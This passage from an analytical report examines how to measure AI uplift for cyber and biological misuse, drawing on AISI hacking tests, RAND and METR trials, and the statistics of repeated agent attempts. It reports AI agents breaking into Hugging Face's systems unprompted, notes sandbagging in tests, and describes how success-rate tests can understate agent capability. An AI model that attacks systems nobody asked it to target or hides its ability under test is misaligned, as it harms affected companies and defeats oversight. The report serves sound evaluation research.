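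The Hugging Face incident also matters for misuse, because someone could deliberately set similar agents on a target. OpenAI warns of this and expects other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable ability soon. The attacker would be a participant in the ordinary sense used in uplift trials, and their uplift could be very large. The incident can't show how large, because the agents picked the target themselves and did not always coordinate well, whereas an attacker would have to keep hundreds of agents working on a goal they had not chosen.

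### How fast autonomous ability is growing

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates how long each of the institute's short hacking tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI thought the length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even that trend. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend, partly because it was running out of hard tasks. Only six took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI has since built harder simulated networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models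 broke into the hardest network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) counts 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, all successful, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the quickest at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9 also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still judged the progress serious enough to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

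### Why the 2025 trial and the 2026 tests look so different

RAND's trial of cyberattack skills found mostly insignificant effects of AI on whether people completed an attack. A reader who knew only that trial might think AI barely matters to hackers, and a reader who knew only the Zero Energy result might think that anyone can now break into a company. The two studies differed in almost every respect:

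| | RAND's trial | AISI's Zero Energy test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Released by August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Tools | Chatbots | Agents that act on computers |
| Who attacked | People below expert level | The model alone |
| Safeguards | On | Off |
| Question | How much more do people achieve with AI? | Can the model complete an attack by itself? |

Differences between the models probably explain much of the contrast. The newest models in RAND's trial came out in August 2025, about 15 months before AISI published its Zero Energy results. If the length of task that models can handle had kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would have grown about ninefold in that time. AISI's measurements suggest it grew faster.

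Progress can also look more sudden than it is when success requires many steps in a row. The Last Ones, one of AISI's earlier simulated networks, takes 32 steps. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time, without retrying, would complete all 32 in about 3 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it would complete them in 72 percent. These figures are too low for real agents, which can retry, but steady improvement would still produce a similar jump from almost never finishing to usually finishing.

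How much of a model's ability people can use depends on the tools around it. A chatbot's user has to carry out each suggestion and describe the result, while an agent can try something, read the error and try again thousands of times. UK AISI allowed agents up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks. The heaviest user in Active Site's biology trial used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, about one seventieth as many. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that performance rose with more computing and showed no sign of levelling off. AISI has since concluded that tests with a fixed computing limit can understate what agents can do, both in hacking and in other fields.

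Either study could be misleading because of who used the AI. RAND's participants may have used it less well than a patient attacker would, but they faced the same refusals as ordinary customers. AISI's staff set up the agents and turned the safeguards off, which most customers can't do. A criminal who pays for GPT-6.2 Astra would have to get around its safeguards to have the model that broke into Zero Energy.

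The two studies also measured different things. RAND estimated a difference between two groups of people, while AISI measured a level of performance without a comparison group, so both results can be correct. If people in 2025 succeeded about as often with a chatbot as without one, and an agent in 2026 succeeds every time, the later result doesn't show that RAND mismeasured the effect of chatbots.

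It is uncertain how far agents' scores against simulated targets apply outside the laboratory. The Hugging Face incident reduces that uncertainty, because the agents broke into the systems of a real company with a working security team. That team also detected and stopped the attack, which could not have happened in Zero Energy. But one break-in, by hundreds of agents with huge computing budgets, shows only that such attacks are possible. Estimating their success rate would also require knowing about failed attacks.

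The safeguards may matter less as similar models become available to download and run without a company's filters. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best at hacking of the downloadable models it had tested by July 2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models that solved RAND's harder chains. If the gap holds, a downloadable model could match GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027.

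## Which parts of the trial depend on how the AI is built

RAND's trial of chatbots gave almost no warning that agents would complete its harder attack chains within months. This might seem to disprove the idea that uplift trials are architecture-neutral, or usable without knowing or assuming how an AI system works. But that idea combines three separate claims:

- The quantity is neutral: uplift means the same thing whatever the AI system.
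- The procedure is neutral: researchers can assign access at random, set a task and compare the arms in the same way for any system.
- The result is neutral: what a trial finds about one system also holds for others.

RAND's trial is evidence only against the claim about results. If its participants had used agents, the same procedure would have measured the same quantity, but the result would probably have been very different.

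### The best case for neutrality

The definition of uplift, the average of Y(1) − Y(0), does not refer to what happens inside the AI. If engineers built a computer modelled closely on the brain, or a robot that could do laboratory work, researchers could still give it to 50 novices, withhold it from 50 others and count the successes in each group.

Some unfamiliar systems would be easier to test than a chatbot. Researchers can keep a robot from the control group by locking it in a room, but control participants may have a chatbot on their phones. If an AI system worked silently inside a laboratory instrument, researchers could replace it with fixed settings without telling participants, so their expectations about AI wouldn't affect the comparison. Researchers can't secretly replace a chatbot this way, because participants have to talk to it.

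Controlled trials of AI are also older than ChatGPT. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for clinical trials that added 14 items, including the version of the algorithm and how people worked with it. In sleep medicine, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tests a specialized diagnostic AI by comparing people working alone, people working with the AI, and the AI alone. People agreed more closely with a reference standard when they had the AI (p = 0.012), but the developers had trained the AI on that standard, so some of the improvement was to be expected.

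The formula for uplift is well defined once researchers have chosen the people, the task, the outcome, the kind of access and the comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template sentence for reporting a trial, with a blank for each of these choices and none for how the AI works. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by researchers at Los Alamos, says instead that uplift "is not well defined" and is therefore hard to measure. People do use the word inconsistently. OpenAI, for instance, has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, with no human users involved.

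### What practitioners found difficult

The claim about the procedure is less secure because it depends on four assumptions: that researchers can withhold the AI, that the AI stays the same during the trial, that participants use it about as well as real attackers would, and that the task covers the route to harm that the AI makes possible.

Paskov and colleagues provide the best evidence on how well these premises hold in practice. They approached 53 people and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. From the interviews they identified nine methodological problems and rated how specific each one is to language models, on a scale of one to three stars. One star means the problem is familiar from other trials and the usual remedies still mostly work. Two stars mean it is familiar but the usual remedies are inadequate. Three stars mean it arises from properties of language-model systems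 and has little or no precedent.

Six of the nine problems bear directly on the four premises:

| Premise | Problem | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can withhold the AI | Choosing a realistic control condition | 2 |
| | AI, or its benefits, reaching the control arm | 2 |
| The AI stays the same | Changes to the system during the trial | 3 |
| Participants use it as attackers would | Differences in skill with AI | 2 |
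| | Recruiting the right kind of people | 1 |
| The task covers the route to harm | Testing only some of the possible routes | 1 |

The other three are participants' expectations (two stars), poor documentation (one) and the difficulty of comparing results across models and over time (one).

Two of the researchers rated each problem separately, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers describe the ratings as a matter of judgement, and the ratings don't directly show what depends on an AI's architecture. The only problem rated three stars, changes during the trial, arises largely because companies run models on their own servers and update them at will. A search engine can change in the same way, but a language model that researchers have downloaded stays the same. The problem of untested routes gets only one star but could become much worse with a different kind of AI.

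### METR's trial of software developers

The clearest evidence on whether researchers can still withhold AI from participants comes from METR's two experiments in software development. The tasks were ordinary programming work, unrelated to misuse.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who did 246 tasks between February and June 2025. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and each project had about 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

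Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, with equal odds. Because METR randomized tasks instead of people, every developer worked in both conditions. On tasks with AI, they could use any tool, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use no generative AI except what was built into search engines. They recorded their screens and reported their own hours.

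The measure was the percentage change in time:

Change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

AI made tasks take 19 percent longer, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI were somewhat harder, and the researchers used the developers' forecasts to correct for this.

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. After it slowed them down, they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Economists had predicted a cut of 39 percent, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38 percent.

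Becker and colleagues examined about 20 possible explanations for their result and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own code and the models' unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. The researchers warned against applying the result to unfamiliar code, smaller projects or later models.

### Developers who would not work without AI

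METR started a second experiment in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. Six months later, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the experiment's results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI.

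Of the developers who did take part, 30 to 50 percent told METR (2026) in a survey that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with working without AI.

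This kind of selection can hide most of AI's effect. Suppose developers have 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, 60 of them take nine hours each and 40 take two, so AI cuts the total time by 38 percent. If developers submit only the 60 tasks on which AI helps least, a perfectly randomized trial will find a cut of 10 percent. That estimate is correct for the submitted tasks but too low for all 100.

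The first experiment had the same problem on a smaller scale. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalled holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Selection may also have contributed to the 19 percent slowdown, though nobody knows how much.

The comparison had other problems even among submitted tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. People who ran several agents at once struggled to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was busy.

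In the second experiment, AI cut the original developers' time by an estimated 18 percent, with a confidence interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4 percent cut, with an interval from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

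### Can misuse trials still have a control arm?

Misuse trials are less prone to this problem, because researchers choose the task and participants can't withhold the parts they would rather do with AI. Active Site recruited 76 people who worked in a laboratory for eight weeks without AI, but they were novices with no established way of doing the work. Professional biologists or programmers who use AI every day may refuse to work without it, and those who agree may be the ones who benefit least from it.

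People who have relied on AI for years may also be worse at working without it than their predecessors were. Suppose 20 percent of trained people could do a task unaided in 2023, but only 10 percent can in 2027 because people have stopped practising. If 40 percent succeed with AI, a 2027 trial will find a risk ratio of 4, though the success rate has only doubled since 2023. The ratio of 4 is the right figure for estimating what would happen if people lost access to AI, and the doubling is the right one for estimating how much more dangerous the world has become. Paskov and colleagues call the comparison group inside a trial the "control" and the reference point across studies or over time the "baseline".

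There is also no clear line between AI and the tools that the control arm may keep. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion long before GitHub's AI assistant Copilot, and that people stop calling a technology AI once they are used to it.

METR has considered several remedies. Higher pay and shorter experiments would make a ban on AI easier to tolerate. Giving everyone a fixed task would stop people from choosing tasks, but would be less realistic than having them do their own work. Randomly assigning each developer to always or never use AI would reduce selective submission, but would deter even more AI enthusiasts and require more participants for the same statistical power.

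Another option is to compare a new model with an old one, as METR did in its pilot with two Claude models, so that nobody has to work without AI. Researchers can then try to recover the full uplift by multiplication:

New model ÷ no AI = (new model ÷ old model) × (old model ÷ no AI)

Suppose an earlier trial found success rates of 12 percent with the old model and 6 percent without AI, and a new trial finds 40 percent with the new model and 20 percent with the old. The formula gives 2 × 2, or 4. But the success rate with the old model rose from 12 to 20 percent between trials, so the participants, the task or their other tools must have changed. The answer of 4 is right only if that change would have raised the success rate without AI in the same proportion.

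Researchers can also compare groups that get access at different times. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 companies, which adopted AI coding tools on different dates. Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change at companies that have adopted a tool and subtracts the change over the same period at companies that have not. They found that both assistants and agents increased coding productivity, but that the gains did not fully carry over to finished software. With agents, this was because colleagues had to spend longer reviewing the code.

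This method needs companies that would have followed similar trends without AI, and a record of what they produced. No comparable dataset of 300 million records exists for attempted bioweapons work. The method also requires the AI to arrive as a separate product on a known date. If phones and search engines gradually acquire the same abilities, researchers can't tell who had access. A locked-down laptop solves that problem within a single trial, but only as long as someone can still find and switch off every AI feature on it. Much of this depends on how companies distribute AI. A brain-like system available only through one website would be easier to withhold than a simple language model built into every word processor.

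### An AI that changes during the trial

Besides the model, the treatment in a trial includes hidden instructions, filters and tools. These affect the help that participants get, and a company can change any of them without notice. An update that reaches everyone at once keeps the comparison between the arms fair, but if some people get it before others, researchers may not know who had which version. Paskov and colleagues note that a trial lasting weeks is much more vulnerable to such changes than a short laboratory task.

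Their interviewees want a fixed version of the model as a remedy, which assumes that the AI has a state someone can freeze. Most current language models do, because their weights, the numbers that determine what they do, don't change as people use them. But freezing a system that learns continually from its users would remove one of the abilities the trial was meant to test.

Researchers could instead give each participant a separate copy of the AI and let it learn. All the copies would start in the same state, so the treatment would be clearly defined as eight weeks with a system that started in that state. If participants shared a copy, it might learn something from one person and pass it on to another. Their results would then no longer be independent of each other, and the basic design requires that they are.

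One solution is to randomize groups, each with its own shared copy, but this costs a lot of precision. For groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

Effective number of people = actual number ÷ [1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups]

With 100 people in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the arm has the precision of only about 36 independent people.

The procedure assumes that engineers can copy the system, so it does depend on how the AI is built. Copying is easy with a language model, but it might be impossible with a brain-like machine that stored what it had learned in physical hardware nobody could read. Researchers could still give the machine to half the participants, but the trial would only show what that particular machine did for them. Similarly, if a trial of private tuition used a single tutor, a good result might be due to tuition in general or to that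 one tutor, and adding more pupils would not settle which.

### Participants who are bad at using AI

Practitioners deal with differences in AI skill by screening people, training them, balancing the arms by experience, or adjusting for experience in the analysis. All of these depend on someone already knowing what skilled use looks like. Active Site could offer a four-hour course on language models because people had been learning to use them for years. When a new kind of system appears, nobody yet knows how to get the most out of it, not even the people who would write the course.

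Short training may also not be enough. In METR's first trial, developers showed no clear improvement during their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. There may have been little to learn, or learning may take far longer.

Researchers could test this by also randomizing the amount of training. Suppose 12 percent of people succeed without AI, 15 percent with AI and four hours of training, and 24 percent with AI and 40 hours. A trial with only the short course would find an uplift of 3 percentage points, when a patient attacker could get 12. The control group would also need 40 hours of training in its own tools, or researchers couldn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of practice.

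The interface can affect a trial's results as much as the user does. The Los Alamos team found that ChatGPT's video and voice version made some of its volunteers' problems worse because its interface was less polished than the ordinary version's. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving both arms the same interface and disabling the AI features for the control arm, so that the benefit of a better screen layout isn't counted as an effect of AI.

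The recommendation to give the control group the same tools without the AI is simple to follow for a chatbot beside a search window. For a laboratory robot, the control group would operate the same robot manually, and the trial would measure what the AI adds to the machine. That would interest the robot's designers, but an attacker would get the AI and the machine together, so a misuse trial should compare the AI-controlled robot with whatever the attacker would otherwise have. Giving the control group the same robot could make a dangerous product look harmless if most of its benefit came from having a steady mechanical arm.

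### Tasks chosen with chatbots in mind

A trial can test only a few routes to harm, so some practitioners want organizations to build a shared library of tasks that covers more. But the routes people think to include will depend on the AI they know. Tests of chatbots concentrate on finding information, planning and troubleshooting. A robot might help with none of these and still let a novice skip the manual work that has stopped many participants so far. An AI that designs molecules might open a route that starts from something new, which the library would miss because all its tasks start from published methods.

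Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more formal way of choosing proxy tasks. Each task gets scores on 18 features, such as its complexity, the chemistry it involves and how long it takes. A formula turns the scores for a proxy and a harmful task into a similarity S, and a second formula estimates the chance that uplift on one is a valid guide to uplift on the other:

Chance that the proxy is valid = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁S))

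In their biology example, S is 0.78, β₀ is 0.75 and β₁ is 1.59, which gives an 88 percent chance that the proxy is valid. They chose these values only for illustration, but with them the formula gives 68 percent even when S = 0, so a completely dissimilar proxy would probably still count as valid. The bar for validity is also low, since it requires a correlation of only 0.25 between the two uplifts, which means that one accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the other.

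Researchers would have to estimate β₀ and β₁ from pairs of tasks, having measured uplift on both tasks in each pair. They can't do this for the most harmful tasks, so Vaccaro and colleagues would start with pairs of safe ones.

None of the 18 features describes the AI. Two tasks may need similar skills from a person but very different ones from a machine. A chatbot might help equally with planning two experiments, while a robot might help only with the one its gripper can handle. Researchers would need to recheck how well the proxy task matches the harmful task for each new kind of AI, even if the tasks had not changed.

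People with AI may also abandon the task researchers had in mind. Some of METR's developers said they chose different kinds of work once they had agents. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) therefore tried to measure how much more value people create with AI, separately from how much faster they work. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of their data that they would never have built by hand. Counting the hours saved on that display would overstate the benefit, because they would otherwise have spent those hours on something more useful.

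The survey relies on people's own estimates, which were badly wrong in METR's first trial. But the distinction matters for misuse because an attacker may pick whichever route AI has made easiest, rather than the one a trial tests. Researchers can't observe that choice if they fix the task. They could instead give participants a broad goal and let them choose the method, though the results would be harder to score and compare.

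### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

The claim that results carry over to other systems is the weakest of the three. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration of people, task and AI. When social scientists repeat experiments with new participants, the effects are typically less than half as large as in the originals, even without any change in the technology. Researchers also can't simply rerun a trial when a reviewer asks about another model, because they would have to recruit new people, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained.

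The proposal by Vaccaro and colleagues to predict uplift from benchmark scores is an attempt to get around this. The formula is a weighted sum:

Predicted uplift ratio = β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

Researchers would estimate the weights from past trials. A company could then calculate a prediction for each new model in days, instead of spending a year and nearly $2 million on a trial like Active Site's.

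The same paper's table of earlier tests gives some evidence that this could work. On one task, recovering a virus, uplift was higher with better models, as the formula requires. The uplift ratio was 1.32 for people with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 with the later Claude Opus 4, and 1.97 with the still later Opus 4.5.

But the table also lists ratios of 2.1 and 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from trials of written plans. The model's benchmark scores were presumably the same each time, so a single formula based on them would predict the same uplift in all three cases. Researchers would need a separate formula for each task, but the table has only nine uplift ratios, from five evaluations. With so few data points, a formula that uses several benchmarks could fit these ratios almost perfectly and still predict new ones badly.

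A larger experiment on harmless questions also gives reason for doubt. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured accuracy on 396 exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning for people alone, two language models alone, and people using each model. GPT-4o alone beat the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 25 percentage points on average, but the gap was only 9 or 5 points when people used the models, depending on whether people had first tried the question themselves.

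The models' accuracy on a question only weakly predicted how much they improved people's answers to it. The correlation was about 0.26, which accounts for roughly 7 percent of the variation. Similarly, in Bean and colleagues' medical experiment, models' scores on exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them on the same topics.

Neither study directly tests the proposal. Both examined which questions or scenarios people would do well on, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues want to predict average uplift from one model to the next, and averaging largely cancels out random variation between questions. Both also used old models. *ChatBench* does show that the kind of benchmark matters. When the models could reply with only the letter of an answer, their scores differed from those of people using them by 21 points on average. The difference fell to 10 when the models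 could reply freely, as they would to a real user.

The more basic difficulty is that the weights are fitted to the systems in past trials. Suppose trials of chatbots suggest that the uplift ratio is 1 plus 0.02 for every point on a biology exam. A chatbot that scores 60 would have a predicted ratio of 2.2. An agent built on the same model might also score 60 but help people far more, because it can do the work as well as explain it. A robot that can't read might score zero, and the formula would predict no uplift even if the robot helped people. Because no system can score above 100, the formula also can't predict a ratio above 3, and it gives the same prediction for every model that reaches the top score.

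Vaccaro and colleagues suggest running a human trial whenever a prediction passes a threshold. This wouldn't catch the robot, because the prediction for it would be low. Someone would have to notice that it helps people in a way no earlier system did, which requires knowing something about how it works. SecureBio and RAND's finding that wrong advice held back many laboratory novices helps here because it suggests which improvements would matter. A company could also commit in advance to a human trial whenever a system gains a new way of acting, such as control of a computer or a mechanical arm, even if its benchmark scores have hardly changed.

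## Whether the trial can measure AI that acts on its own

In a trial of a chatbot, the participant does the work and the AI gives advice, but with an agent, the participant may type one instruction and wait. Researchers can still run an uplift trial on an agent, but they learn less from it as the participant does less. The trial also doesn't measure the risk of harm that nobody wanted, because it is designed to measure how much AI helps people who intend harm.

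### A person still chooses to use the agent

Someone who sends an agent to attack a company could have attempted the attack with other tools, so researchers can still compare people with and without the agent. The formula for uplift applies however little of the work the person does.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who would fit such a trial. Researchers at OALABS, a security research group, recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server where the attacker had run Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex. The attacker often gave only vague instructions and left Claude to work out the details. Nobody knows how many of the 14 companies the same person would have breached without agents, but a trial with people of similar skill could give an estimate.

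*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) calls tests of dangerous capabilities "in essence, evaluations of a human-AI team" and argues that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risks. In early 2026, the technology news site CTech reported a test that supports this. When hacking agents worked without clear human direction, their success rate fell sharply and each successful breach cost two to two and a half times as much. But people can also make the results worse. Zhang and colleagues' novices scored only about half as high on molecular biology questions as the best AI model alone. A test without people can therefore underestimate or overestimate the risks, depending on whether people help or hinder the AI.

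A skilled attacker's contribution may be preparation. Anthropic found that higher-risk attackers stand out by the software they build around a model, which lets the model chain together the stages of an attack with minimal human input. A trial that gives everyone a standard agent would miss this contribution. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying such software, the amount of computing and the participants' training to find the conditions in which uplift becomes dangerous.

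Trials with agents also need to report how independently the AI worked. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that existing reporting standards give no guidance on documenting an AI's degree of autonomy. Two trials could report the same treatment, "access to Claude Code", even if participants approved every action in one and only started the agent in the other.

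### When the person adds almost nothing

If participants only start the agent, the treatment arm succeeds as often as the agent does alone. Write a for the agent's success rate and h for the success rate of people without AI. Then:

Uplift = a − h

In RAND's trial, h was close to zero on the harder attack chains. The agent that Sperisen and colleagues later tested solved all of those chains, so uplift on them would be close to 100 percentage points for anyone able to start the agent. A trial that recruited 80 people to start it would add little to that estimate.

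Running an agent repeatedly also measures a low success rate much better than a trial with participants does. If an agent succeeds 2 percent of the time and 50 people each start it once, the chance that all 50 runs will fail is 36 percent. If researchers instead run the agent 1,000 times and get 20 successes, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate is about 1.3 to 3.1 percent.

A thousand runs against one target would be misleading, though, because they mostly show how hard that target is. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) treat repeated attempts at one problem like survey answers from one household, and use the standard formula for groups of participants who influence one another. If the correlation between attempts is 0.1, 1,000 runs against one target are worth only about 10 independent runs for estimating the average success rate across targets. Ten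 runs against each of 100 targets are worth about 530, so runs can replace participants only if researchers have enough different targets.

The trial would still have a use, because researchers still have to measure h in people. One control arm could serve for several agents, as long as people's ordinary tools don't change much. Researchers would also need some participants to find out whether novices can install the agent, deal with its refusals and notice when it stalls. Sperisen and colleagues think installation may still daunt some non-technical users, though a chatbot can help them with it.

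### When nobody wants the harm

An uplift trial has nothing to measure in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, because no person was trying to break in. The relevant measure is how often an AI system does something harmful that nobody asked for, which researchers call its propensity. CSIS similarly distinguishes tests of whether an AI behaves as intended from tests of how much power it gives to particular people.

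Random assignment could still be useful. Researchers could give people ordinary office work, randomly assign half of them to use an agent, and count unauthorized actions in both groups, much as drug trials record side effects. This design is an inference from the Hugging Face case, not a published proposal, and it would not measure uplift. It would also be impractical for rare events. If an agent does something seriously harmful once in 10,000 runs, there is about a 1 percent chance that this will happen in a trial where 100 people each run it once. A company whose customers run the agent a million times should expect about 100 incidents.

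To be 95 percent confident that incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, researchers would need about 30,000 independent runs without an incident. They would also have to make the runs realistic, because clean runs would mean little if the model could distinguish them from real use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "sandbagging", in which a model behaves differently in a test than in real use, as a research concern.

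### One hundred attempts at 2 percent each

Even when a person does want the harm, the success rate per attempt can badly understate what an agent gives them. If each attempt succeeds 2 percent of the time, it fails 98 percent of the time. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent, so:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

Suppose a person without an agent also succeeds 2 percent of the time but can make only three attempts in the same period. That person's chance of at least one success is about 6 percent. A trial that gave everybody one attempt would show a 2 percent success rate in both arms and no uplift, even though people with agents would be about 15 times as likely to succeed at least once over the full period.

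The figure of 87 percent requires that the attempts be independent, and they often aren't. An average of 2 percent could mean that every target falls to one attempt in 50. It could also mean that one target in 50 always falls and the others never do, in which case a hundredth attempt at the same target is as useless as the second. Bay and Yearick prove that the formula for independent attempts gives an upper limit whenever the attempts are positively correlated. If targets' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve that they use to represent differences in difficulty, their formula gives these chances of at least one success:

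| Attempts at one target | Independent | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 18% | 13% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 75% | 37% | 2% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99% | 58% | 2% |

Data from ordinary programming suggest that the correction can be large. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten AI models 280 chains of 20 coding requests, in which each request built on the work before it. On average, a model completed 51 percent of the chains in a single attempt and 71 percent in at least one of eight attempts. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to complete over 99 percent. Switching models doesn't reliably help either, because all ten models failed on 16 percent of the chains on the first attempt. If the models' failures had been independent, fewer than one chain would be expected to have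 this result.

Hacking may have a different correlation from programming, but the agents in CTech's report had a similar weakness. They kept trying variations of a method that had already failed, whereas human researchers tended to change direction sooner. The formula also doesn't account for defenders, who could lower the chances further by noticing the first few attempts and blocking the rest. Nor does it account for an agent that learned from its failures, which would raise them.

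Correlation between attempts doesn't change the average number of successes. A hundred attempts with a 2 percent chance each produce two successes on average, whether they are spread evenly or clustered on a few easy targets. Correlation matters a great deal to an attacker who needs to get into one particular organization, while a criminal who will take any victim can move on to easier ones. For society, the expected number of break-ins is the same.

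Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) name these effects separately in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. "Efficacy uplift" is a higher chance of success per attack, "volume uplift" is a larger number of attacks, and "target uplift" is the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims. They modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, using estimates from experts and from language models playing experts. AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase across the models.

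Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which are estimates. But in the one scenario that nine human experts assessed, their estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chances of success. An uplift trial that measures only success rates therefore adds evidence about the part of the calculation on which the experts differed least.

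### How much human help an agent needs

Researchers could adapt the trial by measuring how much a person has to contribute. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only watch or switch it off. In the essay's proposed procedure, called assisted evaluation, testers start with no human help and increase it round by round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The user's role in that round indicates the agent's level of autonomy.

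The procedure as described gives an agent several chances to pass by luck. Suppose an agent solves 40 percent of tasks however much help it gets, and the pass mark is five tasks out of ten. It has a 37 percent chance of passing any one round, but a 90 percent chance of passing at least one of five rounds. Testers might then conclude that human help caused the pass. They could avoid this by randomly assigning runs to different amounts of help and analysing all the runs together. To measure misuse risk, the helpers should also have the same skills as the attacker being studied, because an expert approver might catch a mistake that a novice would miss.

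Even very little help can improve a model's results. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, models were told after each failed request only that the work had failed, and they got one chance to repair it. This raised the share of completed chains from 51 to 59 percent on average, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models. A hacker's agent gets this kind of feedback automatically, because its attempt to break into the target either works or fails.

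Vaccaro and colleagues propose adding an AI-alone condition, which is especially useful for agents. If novices with an agent and the agent alone both succeed 90 percent of the time, researchers can test the next version without novices. If the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time alone but only 40 percent with novices, something about how the novices use it is lowering their success rate, and better instructions might help.

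A trial could also fix the success rate and measure the human hours needed to reach it. Suppose a team needs 100 hours of work for an even chance of completing an attack without AI, and four hours with an agent. The agent has cut the human work by a factor of 25, though the success rate is the same in both arms. This approach is an inference from the cases, although CSIS comes close to it when it asks "how many hands it removes from the workflow" and recommends recording the human interventions that remain.

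Researchers would have to count the user's hours of attention, since an agent can run overnight while the user sleeps. METR's developers found it hard to report their own hours when they ran several agents at once, so a log of instructions and approvals would be more reliable. If no novice in the control arm reaches the chosen success rate within the time limit, researchers can estimate only the minimum number of hours saved.

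Money is another scale that can measure both people and AI. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tests security agents under spending caps and counts a challenge as solved at a given cap only if the agent stayed within it. The paper applies this method to AI working alone, but researchers could add the cost of people's time. Suppose an agent's attempt costs $5 and succeeds 2 percent of the time, while a person's attempt costs $400 in wages and succeeds 10 percent of the time. The agent is a fifth as likely to succeed per attempt, but it costs an average of $250 per success, compared with $4,000 for the person.

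Researchers could also count each participant's operations, such as break-ins over a month. This suggestion is also an inference from the cases, but the count would measure the volume uplift that Murray and colleagues could only estimate. The analysis should compare operators, not individual targets, since one unusually skilled person might account for dozens of break-ins. Thirty copies of one practice network would be a poor substitute for 30 different networks, because an agent that can break into one copy can probably break into them all.

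### Biology: the AI decides and others do the work

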